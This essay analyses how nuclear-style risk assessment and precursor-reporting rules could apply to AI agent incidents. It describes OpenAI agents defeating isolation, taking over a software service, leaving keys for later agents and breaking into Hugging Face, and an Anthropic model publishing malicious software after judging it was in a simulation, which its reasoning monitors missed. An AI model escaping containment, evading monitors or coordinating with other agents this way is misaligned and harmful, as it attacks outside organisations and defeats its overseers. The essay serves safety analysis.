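Like attackers, AI agents may look for ways round a safeguard. OpenAI's agents did so mainly when their tasks were very hard. The 198 unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the ExploitGym test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them work for longer.

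A failure rate averaged over all the tasks would therefore be weak evidence about an agent given several days to work on an impossible task.

Repairs can also have less effect than they would in a machine. OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used to take over the software service in June. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had found another way to the internet through it.

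A safeguard may fail because of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation. They caught the other incidents. This result should not be treated as a one-in-three chance of failure in every case, since the monitors would probably keep missing models that reason in the same way.

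Researchers can still use probabilities, because a branch probability can depend on what the agent is trying to do. They can give agents impossible tasks, plenty of time and an apparent way out, then measure how often a safeguard holds. Anthropic has built a test like this, in which the only solution is outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models were willing to in about 30%.

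In a related experiment, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the company's infrastructure when they had the instructions and software it uses in ordinary products. This result would help estimate how often such incidents will start, but it wouldn't reduce the conditional probability for July's break-in, because the calculation takes the break-in as given.

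The usefulness of these tests still depends on how realistic they are. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. The company is therefore cautious about using the results to predict what the models would do elsewhere.

### When the system has changed by the time of the analysis

OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July, four days before METR's team arrived. OpenAI had good reasons to stop, but METR then couldn't run the model again to see whether it would have gone further. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. At a nuclear plant, the generators are usually still there when the analysis begins, and many other plants have similar ones.

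Safeguards change too. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the team might now stop the same behaviour before agents reach another company. A failure rate from July would then be out of date by October, and a fall in the yearly number of precursors would be hard to interpret.

A fairly strong reply for a single event is that the conditional probability describes the system as it was at the time, so later improvements don't make it wrong. A developer could keep a secure copy of the model and its test environment for investigators, as Anthropic effectively did when it replayed its incidents. The changes between models may also be small compared with the other uncertainties. A fall from 80% to 30% is less than a factor of three, so using the older figure would barely affect the calculation for Hugging Face.

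Scores from different years are still hard to compare. An analyst could rescore old events as if the new safeguards had been in place, but this would estimate how dangerous the same behaviour would be now, rather than how dangerous it was then.

### When nobody has drawn the path

The event tree for Hugging Face has a serious omission, which became visible on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Agents using a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the software service. They used the keys to regain administrator control of the service, then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says this activity wasn't part of the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear how close it brought the agents to any model's weights.

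An analyst working on 13 July might easily have assumed that locking out the agents would end the danger. The tree would then have had no branch for a second group of agents that inherited the first group's keys, so the calculated probability of that path would have been zero.

Anthropic's incidents also took unexpected paths. Mythos 5 published its malicious software to attack a fictional company, but a real security company's scanner installed it automatically. The model didn't know this company existed. Anthropic says it had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

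A branch for "everything else" could cover such gaps, but its probability would be a guess, and that guess could decide the result. If the guess were 10⁻⁵, the middle estimate for Hugging Face would rise from 7×10⁻⁶ to 1.7×10⁻⁵, and every event with the same branch would be above the threshold regardless of its other branches. If it were 10⁻⁷, the estimate would barely change.

Risk models improve when investigators add the paths that incidents reveal, as nuclear analysts did with fires after Browns Ferry. Any tree for a similar AI incident should now include keys and messages left for later agents. This makes the tree worth drawing even when its probability estimates are poor. Learning from incidents can't add paths that no incident has revealed yet, and for AI those might include the most dangerous ones.

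### Simpler rules on the same events

A regulator could use a less demanding rule than the NRC's. Three possibilities are:

- Bands: estimate the probability only to the nearest band, with each band covering a factor of ten, and count events in the bands from 10⁻⁶ upwards.
- Upper estimate: count an event if its high estimate is at least 10⁻⁶.
- Remaining barriers: count an event if three or fewer of five barriers remain.

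The five barriers here are isolation from the internet, the developer's monitoring, outside organisations' defences, the security of the model's weights, and the developer's ability to shut down a copy. As in Europe's aviation scheme, the count starts from the barrier that stopped the event, but unlike that scheme, it treats every barrier equally.

Two of OpenAI's earlier incidents also help test the rules. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through the software service and failed. Between 26 June and 5 July, agents took over the service, and OpenAI then shut it down.

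The May attempt and the June takeover were both further from the end state than the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents hadn't yet broken into another company. I assume that their chance of getting that far was one in 1,000 after the May attempt, with a high estimate of one in ten, and one in ten after the June takeover, with a high estimate of 1. The other steps are the same as before. The estimates for Anthropic come from counting break-ins.

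| Event | Middle estimate | High estimate | Barriers remaining | Rules that count it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt to reach the internet, May | 7×10⁻⁹ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 5 | Upper estimate |
| Takeover of the software service, June | 7×10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻³ | 4 | Upper estimate |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | 7×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻³ | 3 | All three |
| Anthropic's open connection, January to July | 7×10⁻⁷ | 7×10⁻⁵ | 2 | Upper estimate, barriers |

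Using bands gives a manageable list of one event, but the bands are far narrower than the uncertainty. The Hugging Face break-in is one band above Anthropic's open connection, while the inputs for the break-in alone could put it in any of eight or nine bands. The rule would also have missed the June takeover, only two weeks before the break-in. Bands would be most useful for comparing similar events scored by the same people with the same assumptions.

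The upper-estimate rule would have flagged both earlier incidents, which might have prompted OpenAI to act sooner. But the rule flags nearly everything. OpenAI's review of one training run found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and a developer might have to report every attempt. Regulators might then stop paying attention, a risk of low thresholds that the National Academy of Engineering committee warned about.

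The rule would at least reward developers for research, because better evidence could narrow a range and take harmless events off the list. It would also tempt them to set their high estimates too low. A regulator could limit this by setting a standard high estimate for each safeguard and allowing a lower one only if the developer had tested that safeguard.

Counting barriers needs the fewest assumptions, because investigators can often tell from records whether monitoring raised an alert or an organisation locked an agent out, without estimating how likely either was. Under this rule, both of the episodes in which models broke into real organisations count, and neither of the earlier ones does.

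The ranking by barriers left is doubtful, though. Anthropic's incidents have fewer left than the Hugging Face break-in, mainly because the two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. But OpenAI's agents had defeated an isolation system meant to hold them, and hundreds had worked together, while each of Anthropic's models worked alone through a connection that was already open. The count treats a missing barrier and a defeated one alike, although defeating one is better evidence of what the agents could do to the rest.

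The calculation also assumes that the remaining barriers fail independently. At OpenAI, the software service let agents communicate, reach the internet and leave keys for others, so one weakness undermined several protections. The three barriers that seemed to remain on 13 July may therefore have given less protection than three independent ones would.

Raising the cut-off from three barriers to four would have counted the June takeover without adding the failed attempt in May. But it is easy to choose a cut-off that works after seeing which event came before the break-in, so a regulator would need to try this one on many more incidents, including ones that led to nothing.
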